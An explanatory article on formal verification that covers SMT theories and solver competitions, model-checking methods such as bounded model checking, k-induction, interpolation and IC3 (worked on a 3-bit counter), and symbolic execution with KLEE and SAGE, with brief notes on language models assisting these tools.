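When a proof does not depend on what a component computes, an engineer can replace the component with an uninterpreted function f, which is constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. A proof found this way holds for every possible f, but a counterexample may rely on an f that behaves unlike the real component.

Arrays, which solvers use to model memory, need one more rule. After a program writes the value v at position i, reading position j gives v if i = j, and the old value at j otherwise. Each such read can split the problem into two cases, which is one reason programs with many pointers are slow to check.

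Most programs mix theories. Here is another of Monniaux's examples, with integer variables:

```
f(x) ≠ f(y)
and x = z + 1
and z = y − 1
```

The Nelson–Oppen method gives the first line to a solver for functions and the others to a solver for arithmetic. The arithmetic solver derives x = y and passes this equality to the function solver. The function solver then derives f(x) = f(y), so the formula is unsatisfiable.

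Exchanging single equalities in this way is enough for linear real arithmetic. Over the integers, 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 implies only that x equals 1 or 2, so the solver also has to split cases. The standard method requires that the theories share no symbols except equality, and that any formula satisfiable in one of the theories can also be satisfied over an infinite set of values. A machine word has only finitely many possible values, so solvers need other ways to combine machine words with other theories.

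### What each theory costs

A theory is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer for every formula in it. The table covers formulas without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists").

| Theory | Conditions joined only by "and" | With "or" as well |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and uninterpreted functions | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Linear real arithmetic | polynomial time | NP-complete |
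| Linear integer arithmetic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Machine words | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | NP-hard, decidable | NP-hard, decidable |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | undecidable | undecidable |

Simplex can take exponential time on contrived examples, but other algorithms for linear real arithmetic run in polynomial time. The entries for machine words count a 64-bit variable as 64 symbols. If a short formula can contain a word declared to be a million bits long, the problem becomes much harder. Nonlinear arithmetic, which allows products of variables, is decidable over the reals, but the complete methods that solvers use can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables.

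These results determine which models of a system a solver can handle. A program that multiplies two mathematical integers requires an undecidable theory. The same program on 64-bit words is decidable because it has finitely many states, though the solver may still fail on the multiplication in practice. A ReLU network with fixed weights needs only linear real arithmetic with "or". The table does not cover a robot arm whose model contains sines of unknown angles, and real arithmetic with the sine function is undecidable in general.

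### The solvers in competition

Z3, from Microsoft, and cvc5, developed mainly at Stanford and the University of Iowa, support a wide range of theories. Bitwuzla, from Stanford, focuses on machine words, floating-point numbers, arrays and functions. It mixes the two designs by starting from a simplified formula about machine words and adding facts about the other theories only as needed (Niemetz and Preiner, 2025, *Bitwuzla at the SMT-COMP 2025*).

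SMT-COMP is the annual competition for SMT solvers. In the 2025 single-query track, each solver had 20 minutes per formula. "QF" in a category's name means that its formulas have no quantifiers.

| Subject of the formulas | Category | Best solver | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and functions | QF_Equality | Yices2 | 3,821 of 3,821 |
| Machine words and arrays | QF_ABV | Bitwuzla | 7,555 of 7,574 |
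| Machine words | QF_BV | Bitwuzla-MachBV | 10,523 of 10,703 |
| Linear arithmetic with functions or arrays | QF_Equality_LinearArith | SMTInterpol | 1,798 of 1,936 |
| Floating-point numbers | FPArith | Bitwuzla | 1,751 of 1,849 |
| Machine words, with quantifiers | BV | cvc5 | 952 of 1,040 |
| Many theories, with quantifiers | AUFBVDTNIRA | cvc5 | 1,479 of 2,520 |
| Arrays and nonlinear integers, with quantifiers | ANIA | SMTInterpol | 9 of 78 |

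Scores are much lower for formulas that combine quantifiers with several theories or with nonlinear integer arithmetic. In the last category, SMTInterpol ran out of time on only seven formulas and left 62 others unsolved for other reasons, so more time alone would probably not have helped much. The high scores also call for some caution, because developers have had years to tune their solvers on similar formulas. The competition draws on a public collection that researchers also use to study new techniques, according to *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* (2026).

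Some results include solvers built on Z3, such as Z3-alpha, in place of Z3 itself. According to SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), the winner, OpenSMT, solved 574 of 595 formulas in linear real arithmetic, cvc5 solved 552, and Z3-alpha solved 550.

Because bit-blasting produces ordinary SAT problems, solvers for machine words benefit from faster SAT solvers. Bitwuzllob, which combines Bitwuzla with the parallel SAT solver Mallob, won the 64-core category for machine words without quantifiers at SMT-COMP 2026. Its developers at SAtRes report that it won by a wide margin, though this was the only category they entered that had enough competitors.

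Language models can now write SMT solvers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent build a complete CDCL(T) solver for uninterpreted functions, with no code written by people. The solver was competitive on standard benchmarks and passed its correctness tests, but the agent could not get it to produce full proofs for all its "unsatisfiable" answers.

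## How does model checking prove that a system never reaches a bad state?

A SAT or SMT query describes a fixed number of values, but a system can run indefinitely, and a fault may first appear after any number of steps. Model checkers therefore start from a transition system, which can represent a chip, a program or a control loop that contains a neural network. It consists of a set of initial states I and a transition relation T, which links two states if the system can move from the first to the second in one step. The engineer adds a set of bad states B. A state fixes the value of every memory bit, so a design with n memory bits has 2ⁿ states.

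Suppose a 3-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 modulo 8 at each step, and 7 is the only bad state. The counter runs through 0, 2, 4 and 6, then returns to 0. The odd numbers form a second cycle, 1, 3, 5, 7, which the counter never enters. We can name the bits high, mid and low, in that order, so 5 is 101. Each step leaves the low bit unchanged, flips the mid bit, and flips the high bit if the mid bit was 1.

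Listing these eight states shows that the counter is safe, but real designs have far too many states to list. Older model checkers stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compressed form of truth table. According to *SAT-based Model Checking* (Grumberg, Shoham and Vizel, 2013), BDDs can handle designs with a few hundred memory bits, while typical design blocks have thousands. Engineers turned to SAT solvers to check these larger designs.

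### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for a run of one particular length k that ends in a bad state. It makes k + 1 copies of the state variables, one for each moment, and links them:

```
I(s₀) and T(s₀, s₁) and T(s₁, s₂) and … and T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and B(sₖ)
```

For the counter with k = 2, the formula is x₀ = 0, x₁ = x₀ + 2, x₂ = x₁ + 2 and x₂ = 7. It is unsatisfiable because the first three equations give x₂ = 4. The checker then tries k = 3, k = 4 and so on.

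Suppose a designer mistakenly makes the counter add 3, so it runs through 0, 3, 6, 1, 4 and 7. The queries for k = 0 to 4 are unsatisfiable, and the query for k = 5 has this run as its solution. Because k grows by one each time, the first counterexample found is a shortest one, which makes it easier to understand.

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking and tested it on circuits that BDDs were known to handle poorly. For a 16-bit multiplier, one BDD-based checker spent more than 17 hours on the eighth output bit without finishing, and another ran out of memory on the ninth. A SAT-based prover checked all 16 bits in 18 minutes. The method's weakness showed on a circuit that shares a resource among several users. They could report only that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 existed, because they knew no upper limit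 on the lengths they would have to check. When they broke the design on purpose, the solvers found a counterexample at once.

An unsatisfiable query for k proves nothing about k + 1 unless k has reached the system's diameter, the smallest number d such that any state that can reach another can do so in at most d steps. The counter has diameter 3, so the queries for k = 0 to 3 together prove it safe. But the diameter of a large design can be huge, and Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute it. A SAT solver can more easily find the longest run that never repeats a state, which is also a valid limit but can be much larger. For a 32-bit register that can load any value in one step, the diameter is 1, but the longest run without repetition visits more than four billion states.

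### k-induction

A proof for runs of every length usually needs an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains all initial states and no bad ones, and that no step can leave, so a system that starts in it never reaches a bad state. An inductive invariant exists exactly when the system is safe (TU Graz lecture slides, 2026). The smallest one contains only the reachable states, and the largest contains every state that can't reach a bad one. For the counter, both are the set of even numbers, so any proof by invariant has to find that set.

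The obvious candidate, "never 7", fails the induction step because state 5 satisfies it and the next state is 7. The counter never reaches 5, but the query assumes only that the current state is not 7, so it does not rule out 5.

k-induction strengthens the assumption from one good state to k good states in a row. The base case is a bounded check that the first k states of every run are good. The step case looks for k consecutive good states, starting anywhere, followed by a bad one:

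| k | Run that breaks the step case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 → 7 |
| 2 | 3 → 5 → 7 |
| 3 | 1 → 3 → 5 → 7 |
| 4 | none, because only 7 leads to 1 |

At k = 4 the step case is unsatisfiable. The base case also holds, since the first four states are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The property therefore holds for runs of any length.

This proof fails if the counter has an input that lets it pause. The counter can then stay at 5 for any number of steps before it moves to 7, so the step case fails for every k. The usual remedy is to require that all the states in the run differ, a condition that TU Graz's *Property-Directed Reachability or IC3* (2024) includes in its formula. The proof then works again with k = 4, and every safe system with finitely many states has some k that is large enough.

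That k can be too large to use in practice. In a 32-bit version of the counter, with the highest number as the bad state, the odd cycle has 2³¹ states, so k-induction needs k = 2³¹. No solver could store a query that large. Yet at every width, the counter is safe because its low bit is always 0.

### Interpolation

Bounded model checking throws away the refutation once it has the answer "unsatisfiable". McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, showed how to extract a set of states from it. He splits the query into a part A, with the start and the first step, and a part B, with the remaining steps and the bad states. The refutation yields a formula P, called an interpolant, with these properties:

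- A implies P.
- P and B together are unsatisfiable.
- P uses only variables that occur in both A and B, which here are the bits of x₁.

The first property means that P contains every state the system can reach in one step. P may contain other states too, so it over-approximates the set of states reachable in one step. The second property means that no state in P can reach a bad state within the steps that B covers.

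For the counter, let A be x₀ = 0 and x₁ = x₀ + 2, and let B be x₂ = x₁ + 2 and (x₁ = 7 or x₂ = 7). Using only clauses from B, resolution can derive the clause (low₁), because 7 is odd and a step never changes the low bit. The rest of the refutation takes two steps:

```
(not low₀)  with  (low₀ or not low₁)  gives  (not low₁)
(not low₁)  with  (low₁)              gives  the empty clause
```

McMillan attaches a formula to every clause in the refutation. A clause from A gets the "or" of its literals over shared variables, or "false" if it has none, and a clause from B gets "true". When resolution removes a variable that occurs only in A, "or" joins the two clauses' formulas. For any other variable, "and" joins them. In the first line above, "or" joins "false" and "not low₁", which gives "not low₁". In the second, "and" joins "not low₁" and "true", which also gives "not low₁". The interpolant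 is therefore "not low₁", meaning "x₁ is even".

The checker adds these states to the initial ones and repeats the query from the larger set. When the query starts from all even numbers, the same refutation gives "even" again. The set has stopped growing, so it is an inductive invariant, which completes the proof.

A different refutation could have used the high bit, which is 0 in state 2 and 1 in states 5 and 7. The interpolant would then be "the high bit is 0", which covers 0, 1, 2 and 3. The next query would start from that set and find the run 3 → 5 → 7. The counter never reaches 3, so this is a false alarm, and the checker has to start again with more steps in B. Once B covers three steps after x₁, the interpolant must exclude 1, 3, 5 and 7, and no false alarm is possible. In general, the method succeeds at the latest when B covers enough steps for every state that can reach a bad state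 to do so. McMillan found that it often succeeds much earlier.

McMillan tested interpolation on 20 true properties of a unit of Sun's PicoJava II processor, with about 50 to 350 memory bits each. Interpolation proved 19 of them, while a standard BDD-based checker proved none within half an hour each. The main drawback is the size of the refutation, which can be exponentially longer than the query, a limit studied in proof complexity. The interpolant is about as large as the refutation it comes from. The method also wastes work by restarting when the number of unrolled steps, k, increases. Grumberg and colleagues describe a variant that extracts one interpolant for each step of the unrolled query and keeps refining the resulting sets of states as k grows.

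### IC3

*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) presents an algorithm that doesn't unroll the system. Bradley called his program IC3, and many later papers call the method PDR, for property-directed reachability. The paper compares the method to a person who proves many small lemmas instead of searching for one large invariant. Each query covers a single step, so the queries stay easy even when the proof needs thousands of them.

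IC3 keeps a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, F₂, …. F₀ is the set of initial states, and each later frame Fᵢ contains at least the states reachable in i steps or fewer. Each frame is a subset of the next, and a step from Fᵢ always ends in Fᵢ₊₁. A frame is a conjunction of clauses, so adding a clause removes states. If two neighbouring frames become equal and contain no bad state, no step leaves that set, so it is an inductive invariant.

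On the counter, IC3 proceeds like this:

1. Neither 0 nor its successor 2 is bad. IC3 sets F₁ to "not 7".
2. The solver looks for a state in F₁ that leads to 7 and finds 5. Such a state is a counterexample to induction. It doesn't prove the counter unsafe, because 5 may be unreachable.
3. The solver checks whether an initial state leads to 5. The only initial state leads to 2, so IC3 may add "not 5" to F₁. As a clause, this is (not high or mid or not low).
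4. IC3 now tries to drop literals. The shorter clause must still hold at the start and after one step. Without "not high", it becomes (mid or not low), which excludes 1 as well as 5. Without "mid", it becomes (not low), which excludes every odd number. Both pass, and IC3 adds (not low) to F₁.
5. F₁ now contains only even numbers, and none of them leads to 7. IC3 opens F₂ and tries to carry each clause forward. A step from an even number gives an even number, so (not low) carries over. F₁ and F₂ are now equal, and the counter is safe.

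The test in step 4 is relative induction. A clause is inductive relative to a frame if it holds in all initial states and if every step from a state in the frame that satisfies the clause leads to a state that also satisfies it. The frame makes the test easier to pass because only steps that start inside the frame need to preserve the clause.

The order in which IC3 drops literals matters. If it had dropped "not low" and then "mid", it would have kept (not high). That clause is true of 0 and 2 but false of 4, so it holds in F₁ but IC3 can't add it to the next frame. IC3 would then look for a state in F₁ that still leads to 5 and find 3 (011 in binary). The clause "not 3" is (high or not mid or not low). IC3 can't drop "not low" from this clause, because "high" and "not mid" are both false of 2, the state after one step. It drops the other two literals instead, which leaves (not low). After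 the same bad guess, the interpolation method had to discard its set and unroll further, whereas IC3 keeps its frames and adds a clause.

Dropping literals makes IC3 practical. Otherwise, it would have to exclude the 32-bit counter's odd states, about two billion of them, one at a time. Bradley also tried a procedure that needed less computation but generalised less well. On the benchmarks of the 2010 Hardware Model Checking Competition, it found 28 fewer proofs and three fewer counterexamples. Bradley's entry, which came third that year, made 753,335 queries for one reactor model but finished in 178 seconds with a proof of 1,723 clauses.

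### Where each method fails

| Method | Steps per query | Proof is complete when | Work for the 32-bit counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | k | k reaches the diameter | k = 2³¹ − 1 |
| k-induction | k | no k good states in a row lead to a bad one | k = 2³¹ |
| Interpolation | several, more after a false alarm | the set of states stops growing | two steps, with a lucky refutation |
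| IC3 | 1 | two neighbouring frames are equal | one clause |

The counter is an easy case for IC3 because a single clause describes its invariant. A harder case is a 32-bit register that starts at 0 and flips any two of its bits in each step, with 1 as the bad state. The number of bits set to 1 is always even, and no other inductive invariant excludes the bad state, since every state with an odd number can reach it. Expressing this invariant over the register's bits takes 2³¹ clauses, which is far too many for plain IC3. An interpolant can be any circuit, and 31 gates are enough to compute this parity, though the solver would still need to find a refutation that produces such a circuit. Some newer versions of IC3 allow clauses about internal gates of the design, which can make an invariant much shorter.

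Bounded model checking is still one of the best methods for finding bugs. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley concedes that IC3 is often slower at this, but reports that companies have used it to find deep bugs that other formal methods missed. The two methods complement each other because unrolling takes more computation as depth increases, while IC3's queries don't grow. Competitive model checkers therefore often run several methods side by side.

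### Results on hardware

The most recent results come from the competition of October 2025. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report that each tool had one hour and 16 processor cores per problem. The organisers removed 5,412 of 20,532 safety problems because every participant could solve them within ten seconds, then drew the problems for the safety tracks at random from the rest.

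| Track | Winner | Proved safe or true | Counterexample | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, single bits | rIC3 | 175 | 99 | 274 of 330 |
| Safety, machine words | rIC3 | 170 | 97 | 267 of 330 |
| Safety, words and arrays | Pono | 110 | 55 | 165 of 310 |
| Liveness, single bits | nuXmv | 113 | 107 | 220 of 264 |

rIC3 is built around IC3. The first two tracks used the same 330 designs, once with machine words and once translated to bits, and the winner did slightly better on the bits. Arrays, which model memories, are the hardest. Pono won the array track by 51 problems but solved only about half of the track's problems. The liveness track covers properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer", which model checkers can translate into safety properties of a larger system.

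In the bit-level safety track, a proof counted only if the tool supplied a certificate that an independent program accepted. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) describe this certificate as a second circuit that can imitate the original and has an inductive property. Checking a certificate is fast because it takes only a few queries over a single step. Checking all the bit-level certificates took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours for solving. The checkers rejected nine of 992 certificates for "safe" answers.

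Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest lemmas. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), a model proposes helper conditions for an IC3-style checker. The results were mixed on twelve designs from past competitions. The guided versions were fastest on all three designs from one family of accelerators, but the unguided checker AVR still performed well on several small processor cores. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) uses models to rewrite IC3's heuristics and checks each change with proofs and counterexamples. IC3 is well suited to model suggestions because it can test a proposed clause with a quick query, so a bad suggestion only wastes time.

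### From circuits to programs

Bounded model checking applies fairly directly to programs. A tool such as CBMC unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and sends the result to a solver. Proving a property for all runs is harder, because a program whose variables are mathematical integers has infinitely many states.

A loop from Bradley's paper shows the difference. The variables x and y start at 1, and each round adds 1 to x and the old value of x to y. The property is that y stays at least 1. It isn't inductive, because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it but leads to y = 0. k-induction fails for every k, even if all states in a run must differ. For k = 2, the run from x = −2, y = 3 takes y through 3, 1 and 0. For larger k, a run can start with a lower x and a higher y.

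Constrained Horn clauses offer a common format for such problems. Each one is an implication. Its premise may contain conditions from a theory, such as linear arithmetic, and unknown predicates. Its conclusion is a single unknown predicate or "false". For the loop, one unknown predicate Inv stands for the invariant:

```
x = 1 and y = 1                          implies  Inv(x, y)
Inv(x, y) and x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y + x  implies  Inv(x′, y′)
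Inv(x, y) and y < 1                      implies  false
```

These are the conditions for an inductive invariant: it holds at the start, every round preserves it, and it excludes the bad states. A Horn clause solver has to find a definition of Inv that makes all three implications true, such as "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1". In a program with several functions, each function gets its own predicate relating its inputs to its result, so Horn clauses can also express recursion.

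Solvers for these clauses adapt the hardware methods. IC3 generalises a state by dropping literals, but dropping "x = −1" from a description of one state loses all information about x, and excluding −1, −2, −3 and so on separately would never end. The solver needs an inequality. One of Bradley's earlier methods searched for numbers a, b and c such that ax + by + c ≥ 0 is inductive and false at the counterexample x = −1, y = 1. It can find x ≥ 0, and relative to that lemma, y ≥ 1 is inductive. Interpolation can also produce the inequality, using the multipliers in a Farkas certificate. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022) adapted McMillan's algorithm to programs almost twenty years after the algorithm was published, when k-induction and PDR had already been adapted.

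This proof assumes mathematical integers. With signed 32-bit words, y wraps around and becomes negative in round 65,536, and a bounded check would have to unroll the loop that far to detect this. Solving Horn clauses over the integers is undecidable, so a solver may run forever on a safe program.

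## How does symbolic execution explore the paths of a program?

Symbolic execution explores the paths through a program one at a time, whereas bounded model checking puts all paths up to some length into one formula. Each query in symbolic execution describes a single sequence of instructions and is usually easy to solve, but a program can have an enormous number of paths.

### Path conditions

This program has one input, x:

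```
y = 0
if x > 10:  y = 2x
if y = 30:  crash
```

If a program crashes on only one 32-bit input, a random input has about one chance in four billion of triggering the crash. A symbolic execution tool instead runs the program with a symbol α in place of the input number, so the program's variables hold expressions built from α. The tool also keeps a path condition, a formula that α must satisfy for the program to reach its current point.

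At the first "if", both outcomes are possible, so the tool splits the run in two. In one copy the path condition is α > 10 and y is 2α. In the other it is α ≤ 10 and y is still 0. Each copy then reaches the second "if":

| Path condition | Solver's answer |
|---|---|
| α > 10 and 2α = 30 | satisfiable, α = 15, crash |
| α > 10 and 2α ≠ 30 | satisfiable, for example α = 11 |
| α ≤ 10 and 0 = 30 | unsatisfiable, so no input takes this path |
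| α ≤ 10 and 0 ≠ 30 | satisfiable, for example α = 0 |

The solver returns x = 15 as the input that crashes the program. Because x is a machine word, doubling one value near minus two billion also wraps around to 30, but that value violates α > 10.

Real programs rarely mark their faults so clearly. *KLEE*, by Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, describes a tool of the same name that adds its own checks. Before each division, KLEE uses the solver to check whether the path condition allows the divisor to be 0. Before each memory access, it checks whether the address can lie outside the object. If either error is possible, KLEE saves the solution as a test and continues on the assumption that the error did not happen. The test can then be run on the original program to see whether it fails. If a tool explored every path and found all such queries unsatisfiable, it would prove that these errors cannot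 occur for inputs of the size it modelled.

### Concolic testing

Concolic testing, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic", starts from an ordinary run and looks for inputs that would have made it turn off elsewhere. *ConcoLixir* (2026) credits two earlier tools, DART and CUTE, with introducing it. On the program above, starting from x = 0, it takes three runs:

1. With x = 0, the tool records α ≤ 10. The second "if" adds nothing, because y is 0 whatever α is. The tool negates the recorded condition, and the solver returns 11.
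2. With x = 11, the tool records α > 10 and 2α ≠ 30. It keeps the first condition and negates the second. The solver returns 15.
3. With x = 15, the program crashes.

Microsoft's tool SAGE applies this to programs that read files. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar present it in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* as an alternative to ordinary fuzzing, which changes valid inputs at random and watches for crashes. Recording a long run symbolically is slow, so SAGE gets as many new inputs as possible from each run, whereas a depth-first search would get at most one. The magazine article *SAGE* illustrates this with a program that reads four bytes and fails only if they spell "bad!". Starting from "good", SAGE records four conditions: the first byte is not "b", the second is not "a", the third is not "d" and the fourth is not "!". It negates each in turn, keeping the conditions before it, and gets "bood",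 "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Repeating this on the new inputs eventually covers all 16 paths, including the one for "bad!".

*Coyote C++* (2023) calls KLEE's approach online and SAGE's offline. An online tool holds many unfinished runs in memory at once, while an offline tool needs to store only inputs but reruns the beginning of the program for each one.

Concolic testing also handles missing code better. Course slides from the University of Maryland show a function that sets x to the result of a library call, lib(n), and later computes 1/x. A purely symbolic tool can't follow this path without a model of lib. A concolic tool calls lib, and if lib(5) returns 7, it continues with x = 7. But it then has no record of how x depends on n, so it can't use the solver to find an n that makes x zero. *ConcoLixir* describes this loss as a limitation of existing Python tools. *CUTECat* (2024) notes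 that concrete runs also help when a program uses arithmetic that the solver doesn't support.

### Memory, loops and system calls

The simplest model of memory is one long array of bytes. Cadar and colleagues found that their solver, STP, could almost never solve the resulting queries. KLEE therefore gives every memory object its own array, which lets the solver ignore arrays that a query doesn't use. If a pointer could refer to any of N objects, KLEE splits the run into N copies.

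Loops are harder to explore. Suppose a loop counts from 0 up to a symbolic input n. Each iteration checks whether the counter has passed n, so each nonnegative n has its own path, and a signed 32-bit n gives about two billion of them. A model checker could cover them all with one inductive invariant, but plain symbolic execution doesn't look for invariants and has to stop at some limit. A concolic run ends when the loop ends on its concrete input, and it covers only that number of iterations.

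Programs also depend on files, arguments and the operating system. KLEE replaces about 40 system calls with models written in about 2,500 lines of C. When a program opens a file whose name is symbolic, KLEE splits the run into one path for each file in its model and one in which opening fails. It can also simulate failures such as a full disk. For `pwd`, a small program that prints the current directory, these simulated failures raised the share of lines the tests executed from 21.2% to 72.6%. Mistakes in the models have sometimes produced false alarms, which is another reason to rerun each test on the real program.

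### What KLEE and SAGE found

In 2008, Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`, for about an hour each. The resulting tests executed 84.5% of the programs' lines, compared with 67.7% for a test suite that the developers had built over fifteen years. KLEE also found ten bugs. Most were memory errors, and three had been there since at least 1992.

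One of those three was in `pr`, which prepares text for printing. To replace a tab with spaces, `pr` subtracts "position mod T" from the tab width T, and its programmers assumed that the remainder would never be negative. But backspaces can make the position negative, and in C the remainder is then negative too. With T = 8 and position −7, `pr` computes 8 − (−7) = 15 and writes 15 characters into a buffer with room for 8.

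The coverage comparison makes KLEE look somewhat better than it is, because the developers' tests usually check that the output is right, while KLEE detects only crashes and failed assertions. Cadar and colleagues partly made up for this by comparing 67 of the commands with their counterparts in BusyBox, another collection of commands. They used KLEE to search for inputs on which the two versions gave different results, and found a number of functional errors.

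SAGE applies the method at industrial scale. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar report in *Billions and Billions of Constraints* that it ran for more than 400 machine-years on hundreds of Windows applications between 2007 and 2012. It found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. It usually ran last, so the other methods had already missed these bugs. In 2007, Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch for a bug that extensive random fuzzing had missed in its animated-cursor code. According to the *SAGE* article, the tool started from a valid cursor file, with no knowledge of the format, and took 7 hours and 36 minutes to produce a file that caused a crash.

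Bounimova and colleagues also give figures for a single symbolic run of a large Office program on a 47-kilobyte file:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Instructions executed | 1,455,506,956 |
| Satisfiable queries, each giving a new test | 2,980 |
| Unsatisfiable queries | 22,978 |
| Queries that took more than 5 seconds | 0 |
| Time for symbolic execution | 2,745 s |
| Time for solving | 953 s |

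An unsatisfiable query here means that no file can follow the same path to a given branch and then take the other direction. The solver needed only about 0.04 seconds per query. But SAGE had dropped another 193,953 conditions because they exceeded preset limits, so it left many alternatives untried even along this one path.

### Path explosion

If a program contains k "if" statements that depend on different inputs, it has 2ᵏ paths. This one counts how many of its k inputs are positive:

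```
s = 0
if x₁ > 0:  s = s + 1
…
if xₖ > 0:  s = s + 1
if s > k:   crash
```

The crash is impossible, but with k = 30 a tool has to follow more than a billion paths to prove it. Two tests, one with all inputs positive and one with no positive inputs, execute every reachable line. Symbolic execution can therefore produce good tests after following a tiny share of the paths, but it has to follow all of them to prove that a crash cannot happen.

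The number of paths grows quickly in practice too. When KLEE ran on Coreutils with a gigabyte of memory, the number of unfinished runs peaked at an average of 51,385 per program. KLEE chooses which run to continue by alternating between a random method that favours runs that have passed few branches and a method that favours runs close to unexecuted code. SAGE ranks its new inputs by how many new instructions they execute.

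Other techniques reduce the time spent on each path. KLEE first removes conditions that are irrelevant to a query. If the path condition is i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, and the query is whether i can be 20, KLEE drops k > 0. It also caches earlier answers. Once it has found that i < 10 and i = 10 are unsatisfiable together, it can reuse that answer for any query that contains both conditions. A cached solution may also satisfy a new query, and checking it is much faster than calling the solver.

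Cadar and colleagues measured both techniques on the same five-minute workloads from Coreutils:

| Techniques | Queries to the solver | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,717 | 300 s |
| Removing irrelevant conditions | 13,717 | 166 s |
| Cache | 8,174 | 177 s |
| Both | 699 | 20 s |

They work better together because shorter queries match old ones more often. But neither reduces the number of paths. In the counting program, the query that checks whether x₇ can be positive is the same on every path, so KLEE could solve it once and reuse the result, but it would still have to run 2ᵏ paths.

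### Merging paths

State merging does reduce the number of paths. After the first "if" in the counting program, the two runs are at the same line and differ only in s, which is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The tool can join them into a single run in which s is "1 if x₁ > 0, otherwise 0". If it does this after every "if", it reaches the end with one run and one query:

```
((x₁ > 0 and s₁ = 1) or (x₁ ≤ 0 and s₁ = 0))
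and ((x₂ > 0 and s₂ = s₁ + 1) or (x₂ ≤ 0 and s₂ = s₁))
and …
and ((xₖ > 0 and sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + 1) or (xₖ ≤ 0 and sₖ = sₖ₋₁))
and sₖ > k
```

The query now contains all 2ᵏ combinations. A solver that can derive s₁ ≤ 1, then s₂ ≤ 2 and so on will refute it quickly, but one that can't form such intermediate conditions may have to exclude the combinations one by one, as the basic CDCL(T) solver does on the job with n stages. In that case, the tool has replaced a billion easy queries with a single query that takes too long to finish.

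Merging can also lead to more solver queries. On a separate path, s is an ordinary number, and KLEE can evaluate s > k without calling the solver. After a merge, s is an expression, so any later branch or array access that depends on it may need a query. Merging therefore makes sense only where the values that differ have little effect on later execution. Bounded model checking, by contrast, in effect merges everywhere.

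Function summaries involve a similar trade-off. If a program calls an absolute-value function ten times on unrelated inputs, the calls alone produce 1,024 paths. A tool can analyse the function once, record that the result r for an argument a satisfies (a ≥ 0 and r = a) or (a < 0 and r = −a), and insert this formula at each call. The tool then doesn't have to explore the function's code repeatedly, but every call adds another "or" to the query. Papers from 2007 and 2008 on this idea appear in the slides of a 2009 seminar talk at the University of Washington.

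### Symbolic execution in the 2026 competitions

SV-COMP compares programs that try to prove a property or find a violation. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report on 36,402 tasks in C, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. A correct proof earns two points and a correct violation one. A false alarm costs 16 points and a wrong proof 32. The organisers also weight the scores so that large categories don't dominate. These were the three best tools overall:

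| Verifier | Finding violations | Proving properties | Overall | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 5,835 | 25,637 | 31,472 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 7,389 | 20,589 | 27,979 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 7,833 | 17,638 | 25,471 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum score | 12,195 | 48,413 | 60,609 | | |

Symbiotic, which relies mainly on symbolic execution, came first at finding violations but was well behind UAutomizer at proving properties. UAutomizer generalises from individual paths to whole sets of them. The results are consistent with Symbiotic searching some paths and UAutomizer covering all of them, although both tools combine several methods. Software verification remains far from solved. In the largest category, where tools must determine whether a program can reach a given error, the winner, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks.

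Test-Comp, a related competition, asks only for tests. Beyer (2026), in *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing*, gives these scores, again weighted by category:

| Tool | Main method | Reaching known bugs | Covering branches | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuSeBMC | fuzzing and bounded model checking | 1,486 | 8,237 | 11,024 |
| KLEEF (unranked) | symbolic execution | 1,413 | 8,282 | 10,735 |
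| FDSE | symbolic execution and fuzzing | 1,103 | 8,121 | 9,319 |
| Fizzer | fuzzing | 1,123 | 7,967 | 9,317 |
| KLEE (unranked) | symbolic execution | 1,213 | 4,476 | 7,723 |
| PRTest | random inputs | 331 | 4,443 | 3,932 |
| Maximum score | | 1,895 | 14,322 | 16,217 |

KLEE and KLEEF, a newer tool based on it, were unranked in 2026 because no team entered them. KLEEF came first in branch coverage and second overall in 2025, according to Test-Comp's *7th Competition on Software Testing* (2025). In 2026, KLEE covered hardly more branches than random inputs but reached far more of the known bugs, which often depend on rare values. Fizzer's score shows that a good fuzzer can compete with symbolic execution, and the winner combines fuzzing with a solver.

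### Help from language models

Several new systems use language models where the solver or the models of the environment fail. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, keep the solver and have a language model write small helper programs for it. Their tool, Gordian, builds on KLEE. One of their examples computes s = sin(x) and c = cos(x) for x of at least 2, then branches on whether s times c is negative. KLEE-Float, a version of KLEE for floating-point arithmetic, can't solve the resulting query. Gordian proceeds as follows:

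1. It treats s and c as unknowns, and the solver proposes s = 10 and c = −1. No angle has a sine of 10, but the proposal is only a starting point.
2. The language model has written a function that searches for the x whose sine and cosine come closest to given values. It returns about 1.67.
3. This is less than 2, so Gordian moves to the nearest allowed value, x = 2.
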